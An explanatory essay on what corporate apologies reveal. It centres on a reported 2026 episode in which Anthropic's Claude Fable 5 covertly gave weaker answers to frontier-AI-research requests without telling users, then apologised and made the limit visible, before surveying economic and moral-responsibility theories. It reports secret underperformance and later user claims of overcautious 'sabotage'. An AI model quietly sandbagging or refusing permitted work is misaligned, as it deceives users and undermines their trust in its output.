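# Company apologies, reversals and safety promises: what they reveal, and how organisations turn individual errors into company actions

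## What is in dispute: one apology and three questions about it

A corporate apology is a statement in which a company admits fault and expresses regret, with or without compensation or a change of conduct. It often comes with a reversal, in which the company withdraws or changes a decision or policy it has already announced or put into force. It may also come with a commitment, a public statement that binds the company, formally or only by reputation, to act in a certain way later. People disagree about how much outsiders can learn from these acts. Some think an apology shows only that apologising was in the company's financial interest, because any other company in the same position would have apologised too. Others reply that particular people made the decision and then reversed it, that their judgement and the culture around them made a difference, and that they can still deserve blame.

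### The Claude Fable 5 safeguard

A case from June 2026 has most of the features that people argue about. On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Fable 5. It was the first generally available model from the Mythos class, which Anthropic had until then thought too dangerous to release because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. The model came with several safeguards. If a request triggered the cybersecurity or biology safeguard, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the customer would get a notice of the switch.

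Anthropic treated requests about frontier AI development, meaning the engineering behind the most advanced models, differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less well than it could, and the customer would not be told. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the safety document it publishes with each major model. It has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original, in which Anthropic wrote that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

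Anthropic gave different reasons for having a limit and for hiding it. In its *System Card* (2026), the company said it set the limit because it feared speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It was still uncertain how severe these risks were.

The objections began within hours, and on June 10 Anthropic apologized. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted a spokesperson: "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced a longer statement from the company's account for developers, which explained why it had hidden the safeguards. Customers who can see when a safeguard acts can probe it for gaps,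 it said, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. With a hidden one, Anthropic could target it more narrowly, release the model sooner and interrupt very few legitimate users. The company now called that choice wrong and wrote: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." On June 11 it rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and listed the changes at the front.

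After the reversal, Anthropic kept the limit but no longer hid it. Requests that triggered the safeguard would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in biology and cybersecurity, and developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal with a reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported another argument for keeping the limit, that foreign adversaries should not be able to use Claude to improve their own chips and erode the lead of the United States and its allies. Anthropic also made a promise about the notices: "You will see this every time it happens." It warned users to expect more false alarms while it refined the new version.

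Anthropic had commercial reasons to care about both the limit and the anger. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, a restriction the company described as standard across the industry. One heading in the system card refers to the "competitive use safeguards". On June 1, eight days before the release, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a step towards selling shares to the public. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion. When its shares began trading in November, it had raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

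### How critics and defenders read the reversal

The reversal met some of the critics' complaints much better than others. Willison, a software developer who keeps a weblog, welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, had complained that Anthropic would go on using its own top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would concentrate. A visible notice does not address this complaint. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, made a similar complaint and said he had been arguing for eight months that things were heading this way.

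Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, set out the commercial reading on the day of the release, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic had told customers when it switched them to a weaker model, which Lambert thought fair even where it was annoying. But in AI research, the one field where the customer might be a rival, it hid the treatment. Lambert asked why AI research requests did not get the same open downgrade. He argued that if safety had come first, the company would not have released the model with so unclear a filter in an area it claimed to care about, and concluded that it had mixed market entrenchment in with reasonable safety policies. Within two days, Anthropic had adopted roughly the arrangement he had asked about. In a note dated June 11, Lambert gave it credit for the quick change but said this did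 not fully address the trust it had broken.

The fullest defence came from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, though he called the hidden limit a serious mistake and thought Anthropic should have known better. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) he graded the reversal "A+ work", because Anthropic made it within 48 hours and without first trying to defend the mistake in public. He gave the explanation a B- and wanted more ownership of the error and of how it happened. He does not object to a business motive for the limit, because he thinks a company is entitled to stop customers from using its product to build competing ones, whether or not it also fears that the competitors would be careless.

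Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's mistake was to consider only the 0.03% of traffic that would trigger the safeguard, and to overlook everyone who would now wonder, whenever Claude gave an odd answer about machine learning, whether it was holding back. He argues that if a tenth or a half of customer organisations worry about hidden interference, the harm is greater than that of an open downgrade that happens ten times as often. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, first wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the case of those who call AI safety an excuse for monopoly. According to Mowshowitz, Ball came to think that the company had quickly done the right thing once it understood how much people cared.

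The two camps agree on most of the facts, including that the hiding was wrong. They disagree about the limit that remains and about how much trust the speed of the reversal should restore. Mowshowitz admires the speed, but a sceptic can take it as a sign that the company gave up little, or that the anger was dangerous to a company about to sell its shares.

### Remorse, future conduct and pressure

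Some of this disagreement comes from confusing three questions that an apology might help answer: whether someone feels remorse, whether the company will act differently from now on, and what kind of pressure the company yields to. A company can change its conduct permanently without anyone there feeling remorse, and a manager who feels terrible may have no power to change anything.

The June statements are weak evidence of remorse. They came from a spokesperson and a company account, and nobody who had chosen the hidden safeguard expressed regret in them. "Wrong tradeoff" describes a misjudgment, and a person can regret balancing speed against openness badly without feeling that they wronged anyone. The sentence about what users should have comes closer to admitting that the company owed them something. People at Anthropic may have felt ashamed, but readers cannot tell from the statements,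 because a press office might have issued the same text either way.

The evidence about conduct is better, because outsiders can check some of it. They can see whether a request that sets off the safeguard now produces a notice, but not how far the company has applied the lesson beyond this one safeguard. Goldman noted that developers had complained earlier in 2026 about quiet changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, that they thought made it worse.

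The question came up again in November, when Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reported that people using Claude for machine learning research were again accusing it of working against them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when it serves them, but that it had limited some AI research skills in training a newer model, Fable 5.2. That reply is consistent with the June promise, which concerned requests that a safeguard flags. If a model never acquired a skill, there is nothing to flag when a customer asks for it. Anyone who took the apology to mean that customers would always know where Anthropic had held Claude back expected more than the company had promised. The only evidence for the separate accusations of sabotage is the users' word.

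Anthropic backed down one day after an outcry, and it is hard to believe that the pressure had nothing to do with it. Why the outcry worked is less clear. If the company's estimate was right, the requests made up a tiny part of its business, so losing those sales can hardly explain the retreat. Anthropic might have feared losing a much larger group of nervous customers, worried about its coming share sale, or discovered that people whose opinion the staff respected were appalled. Sales figures would not have settled the matter quickly, since a US export-control directive took Fable 5 off the market within days and customers got it back only on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

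Anthropic gave way in the Fable 5 episode, but it does not always yield to pressure. Earlier in the year, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts, it refused the US Department of War full access to its models because it objected to language that would have allowed their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department labelled it a supply chain risk, which cut it off from military customers, and in June the company was still contesting the label. This dispute counts against the idea that Anthropic gives way whenever resisting would hurt it, but does not settle whether principle or a longer-term calculation explains why it acted differently in the two cases.

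### When an apology is informative

An act is informative when some kinds of company do it more often than others, so that seeing it should change an observer's estimate of what kind of company this is. For example, when a train is late, the station plays a recorded apology. Passengers learn nothing from it about whether this railway cares more than others, because careful and careless railways play the same recording. But if one railway also refunds every delayed passenger without waiting for a claim, and careless railways hardly ever do so, the refund is evidence that this railway is careful.

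An apology can be sincere without being informative. The manager who ordered the recording may have meant every word, but passengers could not tell that manager from an indifferent one. An act can also be informative about one matter and not another. If every railway started paying refunds in the month after a regulator threatened fines, the refunds would be little evidence of which railways cared, but good evidence that the threat of fines works.

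"Any company would have done the same" is therefore a claim about how often other companies act this way. Applied to Anthropic, it means that a developer with different people and values, facing the same critics and share sale, would also have apologised and made the limit visible. That may well be true of the apology. It is less obviously true of the timing, or of the original decision to disclose the hidden safeguard in the system card, since a company bent on deceiving its customers would have had good reason to leave it out. Critics answer that one paragraph in 319 pages is not much of a disclosure. Nobody can rerun June 2026 with another company in Anthropic's place, so the comparison has to rely on theory and other cases. How far any difference should move an estimate can then be worked out with simple arithmetic.

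Three views of companies lead to different expectations here:

- On the profit view, companies act to maximise profit, so their apologies and reversals show business interest and not remorse.
- On the individuals-and-culture view, the judgement, values and responsibility of the people inside a company make a real difference to what it does, so other people in the same posts might never have hidden the safeguard, or might have defended it for months.
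- On the company-as-agent view, a company can itself hold attitudes and bear blame, over and above its members, so the "we" in "we apologize" could refer to Anthropic as well as to anyone who works there.

These views are partly compatible. A person can hold the profit view of most companies and make exceptions for a few, and someone who blames the company may also blame its managers.

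## The profit view: a company apologises when apologising pays

Holders of the profit view think people misread corporate apologies because they picture the company as a person. *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger nablatheta, is the main recent statement of this view. It imagines Coca-Cola as Mr. Cola, a man on the reader's street who wants only money. He would let a supplier he has dealt with for decades go under if helping did not pay, and he does not care whether his drinks give people heart disease unless the suspicion hurts his sales. He looks after his image only as much as he must to keep his customers. A man like that would be a sociopath, but nablatheta thinks the word makes no more sense for a company than for a lawnmower that cuts someone's hand, since both are useful things that cannot feel remorse.

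This diagnosis predates the essay. In a 2010 interview in Lehigh University's *On the Record*, the management scholar Jill Brown traced talk of "evil" corporations to the habit of giving them human traits. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Unemotional Corporation* likewise argues that people should stop thinking of companies as people, since companies cannot feel bad when they do wrong. The profit view adds an explanation of why companies behave as they do.

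### From competition to the press release

nablatheta grants that a small company mostly reflects its founders, who are often reasonable people, but argues that when it tries to grow, rivals that will do whatever pays outcompete it. Shleifer (2004) gives the example of child labour in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* Suppose children are cheaper to hire than adults, even allowing for their lower output. A factory that hires them can cut its prices. A competing owner may hate the practice, but lower prices reduce that owner's income, and with it how much they will spend to avoid hiring children. Some owners give in and others go out of business, so the practice can spread even if nobody is unusually greedy.

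Companies can also end up apologising when it pays without anyone calculating that it does. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that survival in a market depends on results and not on motives. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. An economist who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without knowing what any traveller was thinking. Alchian added that companies copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and that these imitations become rules. Such copying may be one reason corporate apologies sound so alike. If apologies keep customers, companies will go on apologising even if their managers have never asked why.

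Owners also put pressure on executives. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) described the corporate executive as an employee of the company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In Friedman's view, an executive who spends the company's money on good causes is taxing shareholders, customers or workers without any authority from voters. His argument is mainly about duty, but he also predicted that shareholders would fire such an executive, or that the share price would fall and new owners would do it, while customers and employees left for less scrupulous companies.

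Friedman also expected companies to present profitable decisions as acts of conscience. A large employer in a small town may pay for local amenities because they attract staff, hold down wages or reduce theft, and then describe the spending as social responsibility. He called this "hypocritical window dressing", but could not work up much indignation about it while public attitudes made it profitable.

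A profit-seeking company would treat an apology the same way, with one complication. An admission of fault may calm customers, but it may also help anyone who sues. Suppose a company has angered 50,000 customers, each worth $40 a year in profit. If it stays silent, 10,000 of them leave. If it expresses regret without admitting fault, 8,500 leave. If it apologises fully, only 4,000 leave, but the admission raises its chance of losing a lawsuit from 30% to 45%. The best response then depends on the size of the lawsuit:

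| Response | Customer profit saved | Net gain with a $1 million lawsuit | Net gain with a $2 million lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Regret without admitting fault | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Full apology | $240,000 | $90,000 | −$60,000 |

The company apologises when it faces the smaller claim and says it regrets any inconvenience when it faces the larger one. These figures would be the same whether or not the manager cared about the customers, so on the profit view outsiders can learn about the lawsuit from the wording, but nothing about the manager.

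The Fable 5 reversal fits this reading, since Anthropic gave up the secrecy and kept the commercially useful limit.

### Where the pressure is weak

The argument depends on fierce competition, but Alchian did not think competition had to be fierce. He insisted that a company needs only some profit to survive, not the most profit possible. In a race the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". A company with a comfortable margin can spend part of it on a moral principle, or on its chief executive's vanity, and still survive. A company's long life is also weak evidence that it made good decisions, because it may have been lucky. Alchian borrowed a calculation in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping when the players are level again. After ten years of playing eight hours a day, around a hundred pairs would still be playing, through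 luck alone.

He also made predictions only about the whole population of companies, not about whether any particular company would change. Economists have disagreed ever since about what he had shown. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the article, notes that mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation, while evolutionary economists value it as an alternative. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, combine the two readings: companies cannot maximise profit, but markets favour those that best fit their circumstances, so economists can model them as if they did. That justifies modelling an industry this way, but it gives only weak support for explaining one company's apology in June by profit.

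nablatheta concedes part of this. Some companies stay under their founders' control as they grow, and others survive in small niches where competition is mild. The market for AI companies is not perfectly efficient, so it matters how trustworthy their chief executives are, though the essay holds that incentives matter more. A reader asked underneath whether founders with a majority of the votes change the picture. By Friedman's reasoning they should, at least in part. He exempted individual proprietors because they spend their own money, and he admired owners of closely held companies who refused to dress up self-interest as virtue. Founders who control the votes but own only some of the shares are in between, since they spend other people's money but nobody can easily fire them. Freedom from shareholders does not make them kind, of course. It means that their character, good or bad, has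 more effect on what the company does.

AI companies have had a good deal of this freedom. According to *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually*, investors' willingness to pay for growth has let them postpone profit and keep beliefs they might otherwise have had to give up, such as the idea that money will stop mattering, but they can probably raise only about one more round of funding on those terms. The legal form of OpenAI and Anthropic also gives them slightly more independence from their owners. Both are public benefit corporations, whose charters name a public purpose alongside profit, and Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, calls them at most "mission-constrained profit-maximizers". Anthropic's share sale in November gave it a great deal of cash to absorb unprofitable choices, but also many new owners who can sell if they dislike those choices.

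If competition tightens, which it still could, the profit view will fit these companies better than it does now. *Unit economics vs the singularity* describes Anthropic as close to proving that an AI company can make a profit, but warns that if progress slows, customers who can switch easily may start choosing on price. Rivals could also catch up by distillation, or training a model on a better one's outputs.

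### Whether competition squeezes out scruples

Some economists doubt that fiercer competition makes companies behave worse. *Incentives and Ethics* summarises the bleakest theoretical results, which give conditions under which a perfectly competitive market of people who care about others ends up exactly where a market of selfish people would. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) changes two assumptions, so that sellers care about their own conduct even when it does not affect what others can buy, and are free to change their prices.

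In the model a seller chooses a price *p* and a level of moral conduct *a*. Better conduct may put buyers off by an amount worth φ(*a*) in money, so what they respond to is the net price, *p* + φ(*a*), and demand *D* depends on that. Each sale costs the seller *c*(*a*) and brings moral satisfaction that can be written as α*W*(*a*), where α measures how much the seller cares. In the simplest case the seller wants to maximise

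[*p* − *c*(*a*) + α*W*(*a*)] × *D*(*p* + φ(*a*)).

Write *q* for the net price, so that *p* = *q* − φ(*a*), and this becomes

[*q* − φ(*a*) − *c*(*a*) + α*W*(*a*)] × *D*(*q*).

At any net price, the best conduct maximises α*W*(*a*) − φ(*a*) − *c*(*a*). Competition changes only *D*, which does not affect that choice.

Suppose an honest label about a product's flaws lowers what buyers will pay by $2, and the owner values not misleading a buyer at $3. The owner can add the label, cut the price by $2 and sell just as many units as before, and will think this worthwhile however many rivals there are. This doesn't work if a regulator or a platform fixes the price. Nor does it work if the owner was making less than $2 a unit, because each sale would then lose money. Dewatripont and Tirole accept this exception, and conclude that intense competition can push very ethical suppliers and non-profits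 into copying their competitors.

The result applies better to some corporate apologies than to others, because it assumes that the cost of behaving well rises in line with sales. That is roughly true of a refund to every customer. But the cost of admitting fault before a single large lawsuit does not shrink when the company sells less, so the older pessimism may still hold there, especially for a company on thin margins. Thanassoulis's model in *Competition and Misconduct* also has exceptions, since markets with many small companies can resist misconduct if companies respond to newcomers by moving into niches, or if the dilemma provokes an emotional response.

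### When care and profit recommend the same act

A good reputation brings in customers and staff, so a manager who cares about customers and a manager who cares about the share price will often want the same apology. Holders of the profit view see this as support for it, since profit alone is enough to explain the act. But Alchian's argument counts against them here. If markets ignore motives, a company whose managers apologise because they are ashamed does just as well as one whose managers calculated that it would pay, as long as the apology is profitable. Competition eliminates only the remorse that loses too much money. To conclude from a profitable apology that nobody was sorry, holders of the profit view need some further reason to think that sorry people are rare in management.

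nablatheta offers the beginnings of one, saying that the few people who really are amoral optimisers tend to gain a lot of influence, and that large bureaucracies make it easy for the others to set compassion aside. The essay gives no evidence for the first claim.

An apology that was good business doesn't show whether the company is remorseful, although even a purely commercial apology can still tell outsiders something if it costs some companies more than others. Cases where conscience and profit would lead a company to act differently are more useful.

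### Explaining everything afterwards

The profit view is easy to apply after the fact, because whether a company apologises or refuses, a defender of the view can say that the choice must have paid. A determined defender can say that Anthropic retreated in June because customers were nervous, and that it had earlier refused the Department of War because a principled reputation is valuable. If Anthropic had dropped the limit altogether, the same person could have said that customers' trust was worth more than slowing down rivals. In nablatheta's version, Mr. Cola makes mistakes all the time, so even an apology that plainly lost money can be counted as one of them.

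Alchian saw a similar danger in economics. He wrote in a footnote that assuming companies foresee everything "nearly results in tautological and empty statements". People also readily believe the cynical explanation. Ashworth (2018), in *Why we think businesses are out to get us*, describes research in which people took many different business actions as attempts to take advantage of them. The fact that a selfish motive seems obvious is therefore not much evidence that the company had one.

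Defenders of the profit view can best reply by giving up the claim about each apology and keeping the claim about incentives. Alchian imagined asking businessmen whether they would adjust their workforce after a rise in wages, and all of them saying no. The companies that happened to use less labour would still have lower costs, so more of them would survive, and the average company would end up using less labour. In the same way, someone who doesn't know why a particular company apologised can still predict that companies will apologise more fully if courts stop accepting apologies as evidence of fault. In the example above, a full apology would then be more profitable than expressing only regret, however large the lawsuit. Defenders can also predict that companies in the same position will behave alike whoever runs them, and that few will confess to a fault that outsiders would never have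 found.

It would be evidence against the profit view if conduct changed sharply whenever a company changed its chief executive, while its market stayed the same. So would a company on thin margins that survived for decades while spending money on its scruples and gaining no customers or recruits from them. But the test is fair only if supporters of the view estimate the costs and benefits before the company acts, because afterwards they can put almost any figure on lost goodwill.

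### Incentives instead of conscience

nablatheta draws a practical conclusion. To change what a person does, appeal to conscience, to other interests or to friendship. To change what a company does, change what pays, by regulation or by taking custom elsewhere, which works best when switching is cheap and there are plenty of competitors. Shaming the chief executive does less, because nobody at the top of a large company has absolute power over it.

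This is good advice even for someone who rejects the rest of the view, since decent managers also respond to fines. But Shleifer's account suggests that appeals to conscience can have some effect, depending on how much money a company has to spare. He thought protests could stop Nike from using child labour because its famous name earned it more than competition would otherwise allow. Protests also threaten that name, so it is hard to tell whether Nike would be responding to conscience or to incentive. It is equally hard to tell in the case of Anthropic, because developers told it both that it had behaved badly and that they no longer trusted the product.

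Shleifer was less hopeful about suppliers with no profit to spare. He did not expect regulation to help them where enforcement is weak, because governments that fight cost-cutting competition tend to lose. He was more optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and people with more money will pay more for ethical conduct. Until then, his argument complicates nablatheta's. Customers who can leave easily have the most power to punish a company for something like a hidden limit. But if they mostly leave for lower prices, they also reduce the margin the company could have spent on care that its customers do not see.

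## The individuals-and-culture view: people inside a company still decide and still answer for it

People who hold the individuals-and-culture view can accept most of the economics behind the profit view. But the limits that rivals and shareholders set usually leave several options, and somebody has to choose among them. That person is still responsible for the choice, even if the company made it tempting.

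### What profit leaves open

A manager who cares only about profit still has to guess what will be profitable. Suppose a company can release a product today with a hidden restriction, or spend three more weeks making the restriction visible. The delay would cost $30 million, while a customer revolt over the hidden version would cost $200 million. Hiding the restriction is cheaper only if the chance of a revolt is below 15%, and nobody at the company can tell whether it is 10% or 20%. One manager doesn't mind the secrecy and assumes customers won't either. Another finds it distasteful and expects customers to feel the same. Both are trying to maximise profit, but the first hides the restriction and the second delays the release.

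These figures are invented, but Anthropic faced a similar choice in June. People with different instincts might have thought sooner of the drawback Mowshowitz described, that even customers the safeguard never affected would become suspicious. And since a company needs only some profit to survive, as Alchian pointed out, managers can sometimes knowingly choose the less profitable option.

Managers who say they had no choice are usually exaggerating. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses between the options the storm leaves him. Thompson applies this to the credit-rating agencies, which rated the risk of securities before the financial crisis of 2007. Investment banks pressed them relentlessly for high ratings, and rating these securities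 brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. Some of the agencies' analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities. The agencies could have lowered the ratings sooner, and when they eventually had to, the consequences were worse for everyone.

The example also supports the profit view, since all three big agencies gave way to the same pressure. Their executives had a choice, which matters for blame, but they all made much the same one. To show that people make a difference, defenders of the individuals-and-culture view also need evidence that different managers choose differently. Economists have tried to measure this by following managers from one company to the next.

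### Who joins and who leaves

Employees influence a company by deciding whether to work there. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he said that working there might be the best way he could help the transition to advanced AI go well, though he was not confident of it. A company can't easily keep someone like that with pay alone if they lose faith in it. One member of Anthropic's alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as intended, has written down the events that would make them resign in protest. A company that finds such people hard to replace has a reason to listen to them before it makes decisions.

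Actual resignations can have the opposite effect. If four of ten managers object to a release, lose the vote and resign, and the company replaces them with people who don't mind, the next such release will pass without an argument. If the four stay and persuade two colleagues, they would win the next vote. Leaving may still be right, because staying would mean helping with something they think is wrong, but it leaves the decision to those who disagree with them.

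The four will probably take jobs elsewhere, and whoever hires them gains people who would object. Resignations can therefore make companies less alike, even when they sell similar products to the same customers. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, although people disagree about how much safety was the reason. If people with strong scruples leave some companies and gather in others, we have less reason to assume that any company would have done the same.

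### An argument about Anthropic's good faith

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who works on AI governance, argued on the forum LessWrong that nobody should trust Anthropic unless its governance changed. He wrote that its leaders had led investors and staff to believe the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and then pushed it. He also accused them of quietly weakening safety commitments and of lobbying against the kind of regulation they claimed to want. He thought the staff were sincerely concerned about safety, which gave the leaders a reason to appear to share that concern. He asked employees to consider how likely they would be to see all this if the leaders cared more about winning the race than about preventing catastrophe.

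Commenters who work for AI companies defended their leaders in different ways. One, an OpenAI employee, replied that executives in a fast-changing field naturally revise their views. Samin had already argued that if the leaders were simply learning, some of their changes of mind should have made them more cautious, but they kept becoming less cautious.

Another commenter tried to restate Samin's case as two possibilities. Either the leaders were still pursuing the mission and every disputed act had been the best way to serve it, or they were no longer reliably pursuing it and were using their persuasiveness and inside information to convince staff that they were. Samin rejected this summary of his view. Drake Thomas, whose forum profile lists a job on the Anthropic team that does the main training of its models, preferred the summary to the original post but thought neither possibility was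 the likely one.

Thomas found a coordinated plot to deceive employees extremely implausible, partly because so many people at Anthropic had left OpenAI in protest at such behaviour. He thought the more likely danger was that leaders meant well and the company still did things that harmed its mission. Leaders might hold mistaken or biased beliefs about what would help. Under social pressure, they might report events in a self-serving way without feeling that they were deceiving anyone. Employees who cared less about the mission might act without enough oversight. Some people might make decisions without thinking about the consequences, or lack the competence to carry out a good plan. And in any big organisation, some tasks get dropped without anyone clearly being at fault.

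Samin answered that this list was closer to what he believed than the two possibilities were. The critic and the employee agreed on a good deal about how things go wrong. Biased beliefs would also explain the pattern Samin found suspicious, since leaders who want to keep up with rivals tend to be convinced by arguments for doing so. Changes of mind that all go one way are evidence that the leaders' judgement is biased, but they don't show that anyone is lying.

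Thomas has an obvious interest in believing this, and admits to other biases, including a social circle at work, a stable high-status job and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings. Thomas thinks the value of the company's shares hardly affects this belief, and has legally pledged half of that stake to charity, but accepts that outsiders may not be convinced. The argument about former OpenAI employees is also stronger against a plot than against selective reporting. People who would resign over a lie may never notice an omission, because they learn much of what they know from the leaders who left the information out. As another commenter pointed out, most safety-minded staff spend their time doing their jobs, and it would take them a long time to check whether the company was behaving well.

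This defence of the leaders' intentions concedes that a company can do harm that nobody in it intended. Someone who relied on a promise loses as much when the company forgets it as when the company lied, but forgetting and lying call for different remedies. Thomas suggested that outsiders ask which people could be trusted to carry out a particular project competently, what biases persisted in a particular part of the company, and which tasks nobody was doing. These questions are about people and culture, and changing incentives alone might not fix the problems outsiders find this way.

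The more power a company's rules give one person, the more that person's character matters. Samin hoped for a form of governance that would work even if the leaders could not be trusted. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, in the March 2025 version that Thomas bought from the state of Delaware, gives the chief executive an extra vote if the board of directors is tied, except where they have a conflict of interest. Thomas also suspected that the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public purpose, might be unable to dismiss the chief executive on their own, though this depended on an agreement that is not public.

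The two sides also disagreed about what the staff had achieved. Samin wrote that Anthropic had reduced its opposition to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, after employees pushed back, and that internal pressure was the only reason the company had done better than other AI companies. The member of the alignment team called the second claim false.

### Whom to blame when many people contributed

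If a company can cause harm that nobody intended, it is hard to know whom to blame. Thompson's 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson was writing about governments but has since applied the idea to companies.

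Some people blame whoever is in charge. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls it a familiar ritual when a leader "takes responsibility". The leader usually suffers little, at least in politics, and the search for anyone else responsible often ends there. A chief executive's apology can have the same effect. Others blame the organisation as a whole, but blaming only the organisation makes everyone in it equally guilty or equally excused, including anyone who argued against the decision.

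Thompson prefers to ask about each person. Someone is responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped to cause it, by acting or failing to act, and were neither ignorant nor compelled. He adds in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that one official can be more to blame than another, but blame need not be divided into shares as compensation is, so one person's guilt is not halved because a second person is also guilty.

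Much of Thompson's work consists of testing excuses such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Suppose any of three engineers, Ana, Ben and Cara, would have approved an unsafe design, and Ana is the one who does. If Ana is excused because Ben would have approved it, the same excuse would have covered Ben or Cara, so nobody could be responsible for the approval. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same.

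He is nearly as strict about "I didn't know." Ignorance is no excuse if the person avoided finding out or was careless. An executive need only have foreseen that a kind of mistake was likely, not that a particular employee would make it. Shortcuts on safety, for example, are likely when a team is racing to finish. Thomas calls self-serving reporting an ordinary human failing. If so, competent leaders should expect it and take precautions. They may not be to blame for each slanted report, but they can be to blame for running a company in which nobody checks.

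An explanation based on an organisation's structure can therefore be true without excusing anyone. After a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, a national commission found that many of the risky decisions had saved the companies time and money, which helps explain why people made them. But when BP's engineers asked for permission to use riskier pipes than the company's standards allowed, managers who could have refused gave it.

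Thompson accepts that this method has limits, since the harm from an oil spill can be far greater than anything the people involved could reasonably answer for, even after everyone has taken their full share of blame. Others think individual responsibility goes further than philosophers have assumed. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call general conclusions about its shortfall "too quick".

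When a failure can't be fully blamed on individuals, Thompson wants organisations to make particular people responsible for finding and correcting flaws in their structure. This requires knowing who decided what. The commission on the September 11 attacks chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have blown the commission apart. The commission wrote that "information was not shared", but a reformer can't tell from that whose job to change. An apology that begins with "we" has the same weakness. Anthropic could fix this internally without naming anyone in public, as long as somebody there has established who approved the hidden safeguard and what they knew about it.

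The people who watch over the structure need to be independent and well informed, and Thompson admits that these can conflict, because those who know an organisation best often have friends in it. Their duties also need to be compatible. The American agency that oversaw offshore drilling had to promote the industry as well as police it, and after the spill the government split the agency into three.

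### Whether companies choose people who will agree

A sceptic can accept all this about blame and still doubt that individuals change much, because companies choose who gets to decide. They promote managers whose past decisions made money. When a difficult choice comes up, those managers will sincerely see the profitable option as the sensible one, so nobody will have to order them to take it. If one of them resigns, the replacement will have come through the same promotions. Their judgement decides what profit leaves open, but the company selected them because their judgement suits the business. This argument fits Thomas's account of well-meaning leaders with biased beliefs uncomfortably well, and it does not need nablatheta's stronger claim that amoral people tend to rise.

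The best reply to the sceptic is that a company can select only for what it can see. A sales manager makes hundreds of decisions that superiors can compare with the results, but may never have had to decide whether to hide something from customers. A good sales record is a poor guide to what they will do when that happens, and many apologies follow unusual decisions of this sort. Someone also has to decide what suits the business, and companies differ about this. Anthropic recruits partly on its reputation for safety, so it has reason to hire people whom another company might find troublesome. The sceptic is probably right that the next candidate in line would often have made the same choice. But that candidate came through this company's hiring and promotion, and a company that selects for other things would have a different one. The objection therefore weakens claims about individuals more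 than claims about culture.

In the forum discussion, one commenter argued that almost anyone would compromise their principles for the billions that leading an AI company can bring. Another thought that most people would not, just as most would not run a campaign to get young people to smoke. This commenter thought the heads of these companies were probably unusual. If the second commenter is right, it matters a great deal who reaches the top. But outsiders still could not use this to tell the companies apart if all of them promoted the same unusual kind of person.

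Being easy to replace also seems to affect how people judge one another. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who?*, model these judgements by estimating how likely the outcome would have been to change if someone else had been in the person's place. A manager scores low if every colleague would have done the same. This is a sensible measure of how much difference the manager made, but Thompson's argument about the engineers shows why it cannot determine blame. A manager can be fully to blame for a decision even if outsiders can learn nothing from it about how the company differs from its rivals.

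People may learn more from whom a company promotes after a reversal than from its apology. If it gives more authority to those who warned against the mistake, different people will make its next difficult decision, even if it apologised only to keep its customers.

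## The company-as-agent view: whether a company can itself be sorry

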